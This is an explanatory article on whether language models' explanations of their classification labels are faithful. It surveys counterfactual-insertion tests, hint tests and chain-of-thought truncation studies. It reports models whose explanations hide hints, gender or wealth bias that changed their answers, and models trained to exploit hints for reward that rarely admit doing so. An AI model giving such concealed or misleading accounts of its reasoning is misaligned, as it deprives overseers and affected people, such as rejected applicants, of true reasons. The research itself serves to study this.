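# Do a Language Model's Explanations Show How It Reached a Classification?

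## What it means for an explanation of a label to be faithful

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue a piece of writing from a very large body of text. People often use these models for classification, which means sorting inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a model might decide whether a film review is positive or negative, whether a message is safe or unsafe, or whether a job applicant goes through. The class it assigns is the label. The model can also write an explanation that gives reasons for the label in ordinary prose. The explanation usually reads well, but researchers call it faithful only if it matches what happened in the network when the model produced the label.

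### How a language model produces a label

The model receives a prompt containing the instructions and the item to classify. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. The network's layers transform these numbers in sequence, and the intermediate values are called the model's activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the following token. The model's context is all the text available to it at a given step, including what it has already written, and each new conversation starts a new context.

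In classification only a few continuations count. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, a comparison of prompting methods for text classification, take the label of an input $x$ to be whichever permitted answer the model makes most probable, given the prompt. Write $L$ for the finite set of permitted labels, and $P(k \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to label $k$ after a prompt containing $x$. The model's label $\ell$ is then the member of $L$ for which

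$$P(\ell \mid x) \geq P(k \mid x) \quad \text{for every } k \in L$$

If the model writes some reasoning $z$ before its answer, called a chain of thought, that reasoning becomes part of the context, so the relevant probability is now $P(k \mid x, z)$.

A language model's computation doesn't look much like a reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that these models process many things in parallel, while prose goes one step at a time. To solve 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the fact, place it in the multiplication table for 8 and carry out the division, all at once, and then describe a single sequence of steps. A model that screens job applications could likewise process the applicant's degree, work history and name at the same time. No sentence could report all of this, but by the paper's standard an explanation need only identify the factors that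 made a causal difference and relate them to one another correctly.

### One résumé, three arrangements

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, a résumé and asked whether the candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering post, yes or no. The résumé listed a bachelor's degree in biology, and the model answered no. The researchers then asked it to make a minimal edit that would change the answer to yes, and it changed the degree to "BSc in CS". In a new session, the model answered yes to the edited résumé. Put into words, the reason for the original answer would be "no computer science degree". The model could produce that reason and the label "no" in three ways.

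In *explain-then-predict*, the model writes that the candidate has no computer science degree and then writes "no", so the explanation is already in the context when the network computes the label. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that chain of thought has this form.

In *predict-then-explain*, the model writes "no" first and the explanation follows in the same context, with the label in view. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, put this as a pair of equations:

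$$Y = f_\theta(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = g_\theta(X, Y, U_Z)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ the label, $Z$ the explanation and $\theta$ the model's learned parameters. The two $U$ terms stand for all other influences, such as the model's general tendencies and the randomness in picking tokens. $Z$ does not appear in the first equation, so the text of the explanation cannot affect the label. A request for an explanation can, however, if it is part of the prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such requests can change how accurately a model predicts. A "no" from a prompt that also asks for reasons is therefore not quite the same measurement as a "no" from a prompt that asks only for the label.

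With *separate contexts*, the label and the explanation come from two conversations. One receives the résumé and produces the label "no". The other receives the résumé, perhaps with a note that the application failed, and produces the explanation "no computer science degree". Each contains nothing from the other except what somebody deliberately copies into it. The order can also be reversed, so that one conversation writes an assessment of the candidate and a second receives that assessment, with or without the résumé, and writes the label.

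### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions. A faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. "No computer science degree" is a very plausible reason to reject a software engineer, and it would be just as plausible if the model had reacted to the applicant's name. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

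People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because they would already need to know how the model reached its label, and then they would not need the explanation. Checking the label against the correct answer doesn't help either, because an explanation can faithfully describe how the model reached a wrong label. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform with a system's help. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the better-looking explanations would accompany the right answers, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system computed them.

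Tests of faithfulness therefore set the explanation against the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests they surveyed, which they lay out without vouching for them:

- The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If two screening models accept and reject exactly the same résumés, but the explanations cite degrees for one and years of experience for the other, the explanations fail.
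- The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If two nearly identical résumés both get a "no", and the model puts one down to the missing degree and the other to a gap in employment, something is wrong with the explanations.
- The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest. If the degree line is what counted against the candidate, then changing that line should shift the model towards "yes" whatever the rest of the résumé contains.

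The model assumption looks too strong even for simple programs. Two screeners could agree on every résumé in a pile even if one went by the degree and the other by the university department, as long as the two always coincided. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions are doubtful for language models. The same model can give different outputs to the same prompt on different runs. A missing comma can change a prediction, so it is hard to define a "similar" input. And models sometimes still predict a sentiment after an experimenter has removed every word that expressed one. They conclude that existing tests do not suit explanations of this kind. That seems too strong for the first two problems, which call for repeating runs and measuring how often the label changes after edits that shouldn't matter. As they concede, the third problem can also be evidence against an explanation,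 if the explanation names certain words and the label stays the same without them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and a determined search will always find some input where it doesn't match the model's behavior. They propose asking how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might do well enough on film reviews but badly on question answering. For the screening model, this means asking how often, and for which applicants, the missing degree decides the label when the model cites it.

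### Describing the process and causing the label

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the process that led to the label. It has causal faithfulness if the label depended on the text of the explanation, which is possible only when the text comes before the label. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns explanatory faithfulness.

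An explanation can correctly describe how the model reached a label without having caused the label. Suppose the model answers "no" because the applicant lacks a computer science degree, and would answer "yes" if the same applicant had one. In predict-then-explain, "no computer science degree" is then a correct explanation, but the model wrote it after the label, so it can't have affected the label. An explanation written before the label may also have no effect, because the activations may favour "no" so heavily after the résumé alone that the model would write "no" whatever the explanation said. Researchers call an explanation post hoc if the label was already settled when the model wrote the explanation, even if the explanation appears first in the text.

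For the reverse case, consider a hiring system that Madsen and colleagues recall. Amazon found in 2018 that membership of a "women's chess club" counted against applicants, while membership of a "chess club" counted in their favour. Suppose a language model has the same bias. The word "women's" makes the model more likely to write an unfavourable assessment, and it writes "no computer science degree". With that sentence in its context, it labels the résumé "no". If a favourable sentence replaced it, the label would change to "yes". The assessment therefore caused the label and accurately describes the last step. But it leaves out the chess club, without which the model would not have written it, so an applicant who earned the degree might still be rejected for some other stated reason.

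*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning text rather than bypassing it. The text should then determine the answer, the prompt should add little beyond the text, and perturbing the text should change the answer. The biased screener could do well on all three measures, because its bias affects the answer through the text even though the text doesn't mention it. Such measures help answer the causal question but not the descriptive one.

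Experiments have found reasoning that seems to influence the answer without acknowledging a hint the model used, and reasoning that acknowledges the hint but seems to have little influence. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the model switched to the hinted option, they tracked the probability of its final answer after each step of the chain of thought. In two small models trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, the hinted answer often became more probable as the reasoning went on, although the reasoning never acknowledged the hint. In larger reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, the probability was high before the reasoning began and stayed roughly level, even where the text credited the hint. A rise in probability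 is fairly direct evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer, because only the added text differs between measurements. A level probability is weaker evidence that the reasoning had no influence, since different reasoning might still have changed the answer.

Some definitions require both properties. Barez and colleagues require that the steps of a faithful chain of thought matter to the conclusion, so that negating one should change the answer, and that the conclusion depend on them. They also require the steps to disclose every critical factor and, with some hesitation, to be sound reasoning. Read literally, the first two conditions exclude any explanation written after its label. That suits someone who wants to treat the written reasoning as the process that produced the label. But a rejected applicant wants to know what counted against them, and for that it hardly matters whether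 the model wrote the explanation before or after the label.

There are further reasons to separate the question of whether an explanation is accurate from the question of whether the label depends on it. Siegel and colleagues expect more capable models to solve more tasks without written reasoning, which would make it hard to ensure that labels depend on the text. They add that a label could depend on text whose words had drifted from their ordinary meaning, in which case a human reader would learn nothing from the dependence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also study only whether explanations describe the model accurately, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In a summary of that work, Mayne and colleagues argue that models will do more and more of their reasoning in a single run of the network, so fewer explanations will help cause the answer. Whether those explanations are accurate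 will still matter.

### Why classification is a distinctive case

In hard problems with many steps, the written reasoning may be part of the computation, because the model needs its intermediate results. Classification often doesn't require intermediate results. Guo and colleagues compared seven prompting methods on five datasets and found that ordinary chain of thought typically added only 1% to 3% to the performance of larger models.

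Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested seven models whose reasoning a user can turn on or off. With reasoning off and no worked examples in the prompt, the models' F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, out of 100) ranged from 94.8 to 98.2 for labelling film reviews positive or negative. Turning reasoning on changed these scores by between −0.9 and +2.1 points. When there were 27 emotions to choose from, turning reasoning on raised the scores of six of the seven models, one of them by 16 points. The prompt asked for a sentiment and a brief explanation, in that order, so the explanations probably did not contribute to the high scores on film reviews.

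A model that can label a review without writing anything may still be swayed by what it writes. Huang and Wang found reasoning that dwelt on a small complaint in a clearly positive review, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally ended in the wrong label. So the ease of a task doesn't show whether the text affected the label, although any explanation the model writes for an easy task could be post-hoc.

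When a model chooses among only a few labels, many different reasons can lead to the same one, so an explanation's fit with its label is very weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. But having few labels also makes changes easy to detect. An experimenter can see whether the label changed without having to judge whether two long answers mean the same thing, and if the model's probabilities are available, can also see how close the label came to changing. Mayne and colleagues built their test on yes-or-no classification and describe extending it to free text as an open problem.

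Checking a label again is also easy. Anyone who can prompt the model can edit the degree line and resubmit the résumé, and Madsen and colleagues designed their method to need no more access than that. They use a new session because the earlier conversation could influence the new label. An input altered in this way is called a counterfactual, and a researcher can run thousands of them.

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have changed the input and checked whether the explanation mentions what changed the label. They have also altered or removed the explanation and checked whether the label changes too. Other studies have searched the model's activations for a label that is present before the model writes the explanation, set tasks with a known decision rule, or measured simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's labels on other inputs. Researchers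 have also compared explanations placed before the label, after it, or in a separate context, and tested explanations in new conversations.

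## Changing the input to see whether the explanation mentions what changed the label

Suppose a model labels a résumé "no". A researcher adds one word to the résumé, submits it in a new conversation, and gets "yes". Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the added word changed the label, and a faithful explanation of the "yes" should mention it. The researcher can check whether it does without knowing how the network computed either label.

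Most of these studies either alter the item the model classifies or add a hint to the prompt that favours one answer. If the label changes and the explanation doesn't mention the alteration or hint, the test can show that the explanation left out something that mattered. An explanation that does mention it may still be wrong about everything else, so the test can't establish that an explanation is faithful overall. Some researchers also argue that tests based only on a model's outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

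### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test. In e-SNLI, one of the datasets it used, the model decides whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled the pair "neutral". When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the second sentence, the model changed its label to "contradiction" and gave the explanation "A man is not a tall person." The test counts this explanation as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the colour.

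Atanasova and colleagues trained versions of T5-base, a small language model, to produce labels and explanations. To find words that changed the label, they tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, and also trained a second network to suggest insertions. With both methods together, they found unfaithful explanations for up to 37% of the test inputs in e-SNLI, 52% in ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense, and 59% in CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions. A longer search could find more, and they warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. For the three models with the highest figures, the explanation omitted the inserted words in 55%, 84% and 88% of the cases where the label had changed.

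An inserted word might also change the label indirectly. Perhaps "blue" made the model give more weight to "tall", which then determined the label. The explanation about height would then be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not test this. They argue that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway, because the label changed only when the word was there.

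They also built new inputs from the explanations. If the stated reasons are enough to produce the label, an input containing only those reasons should get the same label. For one "neutral" pair, the model explained that people talking does not mean they are having a chat. When the researchers gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment" instead of "neutral". In ComVE, up to 40% of explanations failed this test. The test only works where explanations follow a predictable format, and the researchers could not construct a version for CoS-E.

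### Comparing words that matter with words that don't

Siegel and colleagues identified two problems with the counterfactual test. A model could pass every time by copying the whole input into its explanation, since the inserted word would always be there. The test also ignores any change in probability that isn't large enough to change the label. An insertion that moves the probability of a label from 49% to 51% counts as relevant, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

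Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) asks whether explanations mention words more often when those words have larger effects. They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's label probabilities before the insertion, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \in L} |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

With only two labels, this is simply the change in the probability of "yes". The score is the correlation, across many insertions, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word:

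$$\mathrm{CCT} = \frac{\bar{T}_{M} - \bar{T}_{\neg M}}{s_T}\sqrt{\frac{n_M \, n_{\neg M}}{n^2}}$$

Here $\bar{T}_{M}$ is the average TVD of the $n_M$ insertions that the explanations mention, and $\bar{T}_{\neg M}$ is the average for the $n_{\neg M}$ that they omit. $s_T$ is the standard deviation of all $n$ TVDs. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a score of 0 means that an insertion's TVD is unrelated to whether the explanation mentions it.

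Here are five made-up insertions, each into a different résumé:

| Inserted word | P(yes) before | P(yes) after | TVD | Label changes? | Explanation mentions it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "senior" developer | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| "unfinished" degree | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | no | yes |
| "women's" chess club | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes | no |
| "recent" Python course | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | yes | yes |
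| "local" charity | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | no | no |

The three words that the explanations mention have an average TVD of 0.40, and the two that they omit have an average of 0.15. The standard deviation of all five is 0.20, so

$$\mathrm{CCT} = \frac{0.40 - 0.15}{0.20}\sqrt{\frac{3 \times 2}{25}} \approx 0.61$$

The original test uses only the three insertions that changed the label, and it finds one unfaithful explanation, which omits "women's". If the explanations had instead mentioned every word except "unfinished", they would have included all three words that changed the label, and the original test would have found no unfaithful explanations. But the correlation would have fallen to −0.25, because the explanations would have mentioned "local", which had no effect, and omitted "unfinished", which had the second-largest effect.

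Siegel and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2. When the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, wrote its label first, 24% of its explanations failed the original test on ECQA, a set of five-option common-sense questions, compared with 29% on e-SNLI and 70% on ComVE. But ECQA also had the lowest correlation, at 0.08, compared with 0.41 for e-SNLI and 0.17 for ComVE. The ECQA explanations tended to repeat much of the question, so they often mentioned the inserted word whether it mattered or not.

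### Larger models and longer explanations

*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to 62 models from eight families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Half of the models had only learned to continue text, and the other half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to follow requests. Within each family, larger models generally gave more faithful explanations. In Qwen 2.5, the family the researchers examined most closely, larger models mentioned more of the words that changed the label and fewer of the words that didn't. Longer explanations can't account for this improvement, because they would mention more of both kinds of words.

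Explanation length accounted for much of the difference between instruction-tuned models and the others. The models without instruction tuning imitated the human-written explanations in their prompts, which were short for some datasets and long for others. Asking instruction-tuned models for more concise or more comprehensive explanations could also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Once the researchers took length into account, neither group was clearly more faithful. Comparing two models can therefore be misleading if one writes longer explanations.

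The study also tried a simpler correlation between whether the explanation mentions the word and whether the label changes. This version doesn't require the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Across all settings, it accounted for 92% of the variation in the full CCT, while the original counterfactual test accounted for 6%.

Larger models may do better on this test without having any information about their own computation. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people and capable models may rely on the same factors in common-sense tasks. If so, a model that had learned to write plausible explanations would also mention the words that affected its label. Testing whether a model has information about its own computation would require tasks where the plausible reason differs from the real one.

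Inserting single words also misses some causes. If a résumé already contains one decisive reason for rejection, adding a second will hardly change the probabilities, even if the model would have rejected the applicant for either alone. The test also searches only for the word itself, so it would count an explanation that says "the women's chess club is irrelevant" as a mention.

### Changing a fact about a person

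In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with some relevant strengths, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same. The model still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

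To look for such cases systematically, Matton and colleagues had a helper model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in a question, such as the wealth of the people it describes. The helper then rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 responses to each version from the model under test. They define the causal effect of a concept $C$ in a question $x$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C \to v}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

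where $V$ is the set of alternative values of the concept, $x_{C \to v}$ is the question with the new value, and $Y$ is the model's answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are the same. The researchers also calculated how often the explanations presented each concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two quantities across concepts. Since a single question contains only a few concepts, they used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

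They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions from each of two datasets: a social-bias task that Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) adapted for *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and MedQA, which contains questions from medical licensing exams. Each social-bias question asks the model to choose between two people on very little evidence, which the model can cite if it chooses by stereotype. On this task, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On MedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, Claude 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. The uncertainty intervals were wide and overlapped, so the study doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 was more faithful than the newer models.

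The individual questions are more informative than the scores. In one, two men are helping with a bake sale. A low-income man asks for help with the measurements while a rich man checks the oven, and the models have to say who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always chose "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. The actions were as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't be the whole reason for the original answer. Matton and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which discourages models from making judgements that could be harmful.

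The same question also revealed a bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, both GPT models became more likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. The explanations never gave wealth as a reason. Across the dataset, hidden social bias was more common in GPT-3.5, and hidden effects of safety measures were more common in GPT-4o. A single faithfulness score would not distinguish the two problems, although an employer would probably worry much more about the bias.

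In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but the explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less. These results depend on the helper model changing one concept at a time. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the helper model sometimes made errors and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

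### Adding a hint

A recruiter who asks a model to classify a résumé might add that the hiring manager likes the candidate. If that remark changes the label, it is a cause of the label, just as an inserted word would be. Studies of such hints mostly use multiple-choice exam questions, with the chosen option as the label and the chain of thought as the explanation. These questions are often harder than ordinary classification, so the rates at which explanations mention the hint may not carry over directly.

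Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they took tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models, and added biasing features to the prompts, such as patterns in the positions of the answers and suggestions from a supposed expert. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) later tested nine forms of biased reasoning on seven question-answering tasks. They reduced biased reasoning in GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to give consistent reasoning with and without a biasing feature.

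Such cues can make a model much less accurate. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (2025) measured their effects on a task about understanding sports. A cue called "many wrong answers" lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from about 80% to 63%, and GPT-4's from 82% to 78%. Suggesting option A lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 3 points and had almost no effect on GPT-4.

Later studies tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models did. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), a team that included Anthropic researchers, tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still acknowledged the hints that influenced its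 answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Rewarding correct answers in training raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. In a separate setting, where models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a larger version with 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. Five hints were text, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a claim that the model had chosen the same option before. The sixth listed the wrong answer first. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, though some models might have switched without it. The five text hints produced tens of thousands of runs, and Young counted 10,276 such switches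 among them.

Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates had almost no relationship with model size. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the improvement that Siegel and colleagues found, since they compared models within the same families and Young mostly compared models from different families.

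Users also don't always read the chain of thought, which most of these models write separately from their final answer. Young searched both for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but a final answer much shorter than the reasoning would leave out many things. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that the hint played a part.

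### What counts as mentioning a hint

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young used more explicit hints and possibly a later version of the model, but the scoring method also matters. Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. A list of 38 text patterns, including phrases like "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Asking three language models to judge the cases that matched no pattern raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case and found an acknowledgement in 69.7%. The highest and lowest results differ by 12.9 percentage points, although all three methods scored the same responses.

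The difference was much larger for some hints than for others:

| What the hint contains | Patterns plus three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in metadata tags | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

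The method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and three judges, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third.

In Young's example, a model notes the professor's suggestion of B, analyzes the chemistry itself, and says it also arrives at B. The patterns classify this as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. Young regards both readings as defensible and recommends reporting a range. A mention may be enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present. But in these cases the model had chosen a different answer without the hint, so an explanation that mentions the professor and then claims to have reached the same answer independently gives the wrong reason for the change. The stricter reading is therefore closer to explanatory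 faithfulness.

### Can a faithful explanation leave out the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because it has to compress the model's parallel processing into a few sentences.

Their main experiments used three small models, with questions that take several steps of reasoning. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata tags, or a pattern of black squares marking an option. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention it. The researchers then asked whether more attempts would bring the hint out. They generated 128 responses per question and kept the $n$ responses that gave the hinted answer, of which $c$ mentioned the hint. If someone draws $k$ of these at random, the probability that at least one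 mentions the hint is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Zaman and Srivastava call the average over questions faithful@$k$. When the hint was a professor's opinion, faithful@$k$ came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$ for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With metadata or black squares, additional responses made little difference. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness.

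That conclusion doesn't follow from the high score alone. If a model mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its explanations, it would score about 0.89 at $k = 16$. A user also normally sees only one explanation. The researchers reply that random mentions would make the score grow at a similar rate for every type of hint. But the curves could also differ because the model is much less likely to mention some hints than others. If the chance were close to zero for metadata, sixteen attempts would hardly raise the score.

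Another experiment measured whether the chain of thought carries the influence of a hint that it doesn't mention. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the same question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. For each question, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

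and the researchers averaged them over questions. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning that the model had written under its influence. With the professor's opinion, this effect was distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three datasets. The reasoning therefore changed the probability of the hinted answer even when the hint itself was gone.

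This is good evidence that these chains of thought affected the answer and did not merely justify one that was already settled. It supports their causal faithfulness but not their explanatory faithfulness because, as with the biased résumé screener's assessment, the text doesn't reveal what led the model to write it. Someone who read only the reasoning would not know that the professor's opinion had changed the answer, and would probably expect the model to give the same answer without that opinion.

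Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the stated reasons false. A model can respond to both a professor's opinion and an argument about the question, and mention only the argument. But in a hint test, the factor left out of the explanation is the one that changed the answer, so the omission is more serious than leaving out a minor influence.

They used a language model to detect mentions of the hint, but it was unreliable. According to human annotations, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their findings held when they repeated some of their other tests using only responses that contained no words from the hint. That check did not include faithful@$k$, which counts mentions directly.

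### Do hint tests still work on newer models?

A hint test can only use cases where the hint changes the answer, so if newer models ignore hints, there will be too few cases to study. Anthropic reported a similar problem in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It found that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, and hardly ever in some settings. In later cards, Anthropic said it had no workable test of reasoning faithfulness, because its best tests relied on misbehaviour that had become rare.

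A 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' test found that all thirty models tested still followed incorrect hints some of the time. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, but much more often than the system cards implied. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user's opinion had almost no effect, but marking an option with a black square changed the answer on 24% of the eligible questions. A leaked piece of grading code had the largest effect. Some of the newest GPT models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. So some hints are no longer useful for some models, but the test as a whole still finds unfaithful explanations.

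The replication also included hints that pointed to the correct answer. When models followed these hints, they acknowledged them less often than incorrect ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes get a question right on a second attempt without any help. Excluding questions where this happened still left a gap of 19 points. Few questions with correct hints were usable, since a model has to get the question wrong first, but all thirty models showed the same pattern. Tests that use only incorrect hints, like Young's, may therefore overestimate how often models would acknowledge a suggestion in ordinary use, where suggestions are often right.

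The replication could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1, which followed incorrect hints far less often than they had reported. The model's rate of acknowledging hints was also much higher than they had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but close to the original figure when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same responses. For many newer models, companies release only a summary of the chain of thought. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, an outside researcher can't tell whether the original reasoning did.

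## Changing or removing the explanation to see whether the label follows

Suppose a model writes "The candidate has no computer science degree" and then labels the résumé "no". A researcher can delete or alter that sentence, keep the résumé the same, and ask for the label again. If the label changes, that sentence influenced it. This test measures causal faithfulness, so it only works when the model writes its explanation before the label (explain-then-predict).

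### Four ways to alter the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the main versions of the test. They used an Anthropic assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging about four sentences, and picked an answer after each one. The researchers then altered the chains in four ways:

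- *Truncation.* They cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. If the answer is already the same after one sentence, the later sentences probably didn't affect it.
- *Inserted mistakes.* A second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error. The original model continued the reasoning from there and then answered.
- *Paraphrase.* A model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information a reader couldn't see.
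- *Filler text.* They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. If accuracy still improved, the benefit of reasoning might come from the extra computation and not from the content of the text.

Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy on almost all tasks, and filler text didn't improve it. The benefit of reasoning in this model therefore seems to have come from its readable content.

For truncation and inserted mistakes, the researchers measured how often the answer differed from the original one. Let $s(t)$ be the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees only a fraction $t$ of its original chain. The score is the area over this curve:

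$$\mathrm{AOC} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - s(t)\big)\,dt$$

A score of 0 means that truncation never changes the answer. For inserted mistakes, $t$ is the fraction of the chain that comes before the mistake.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
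| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
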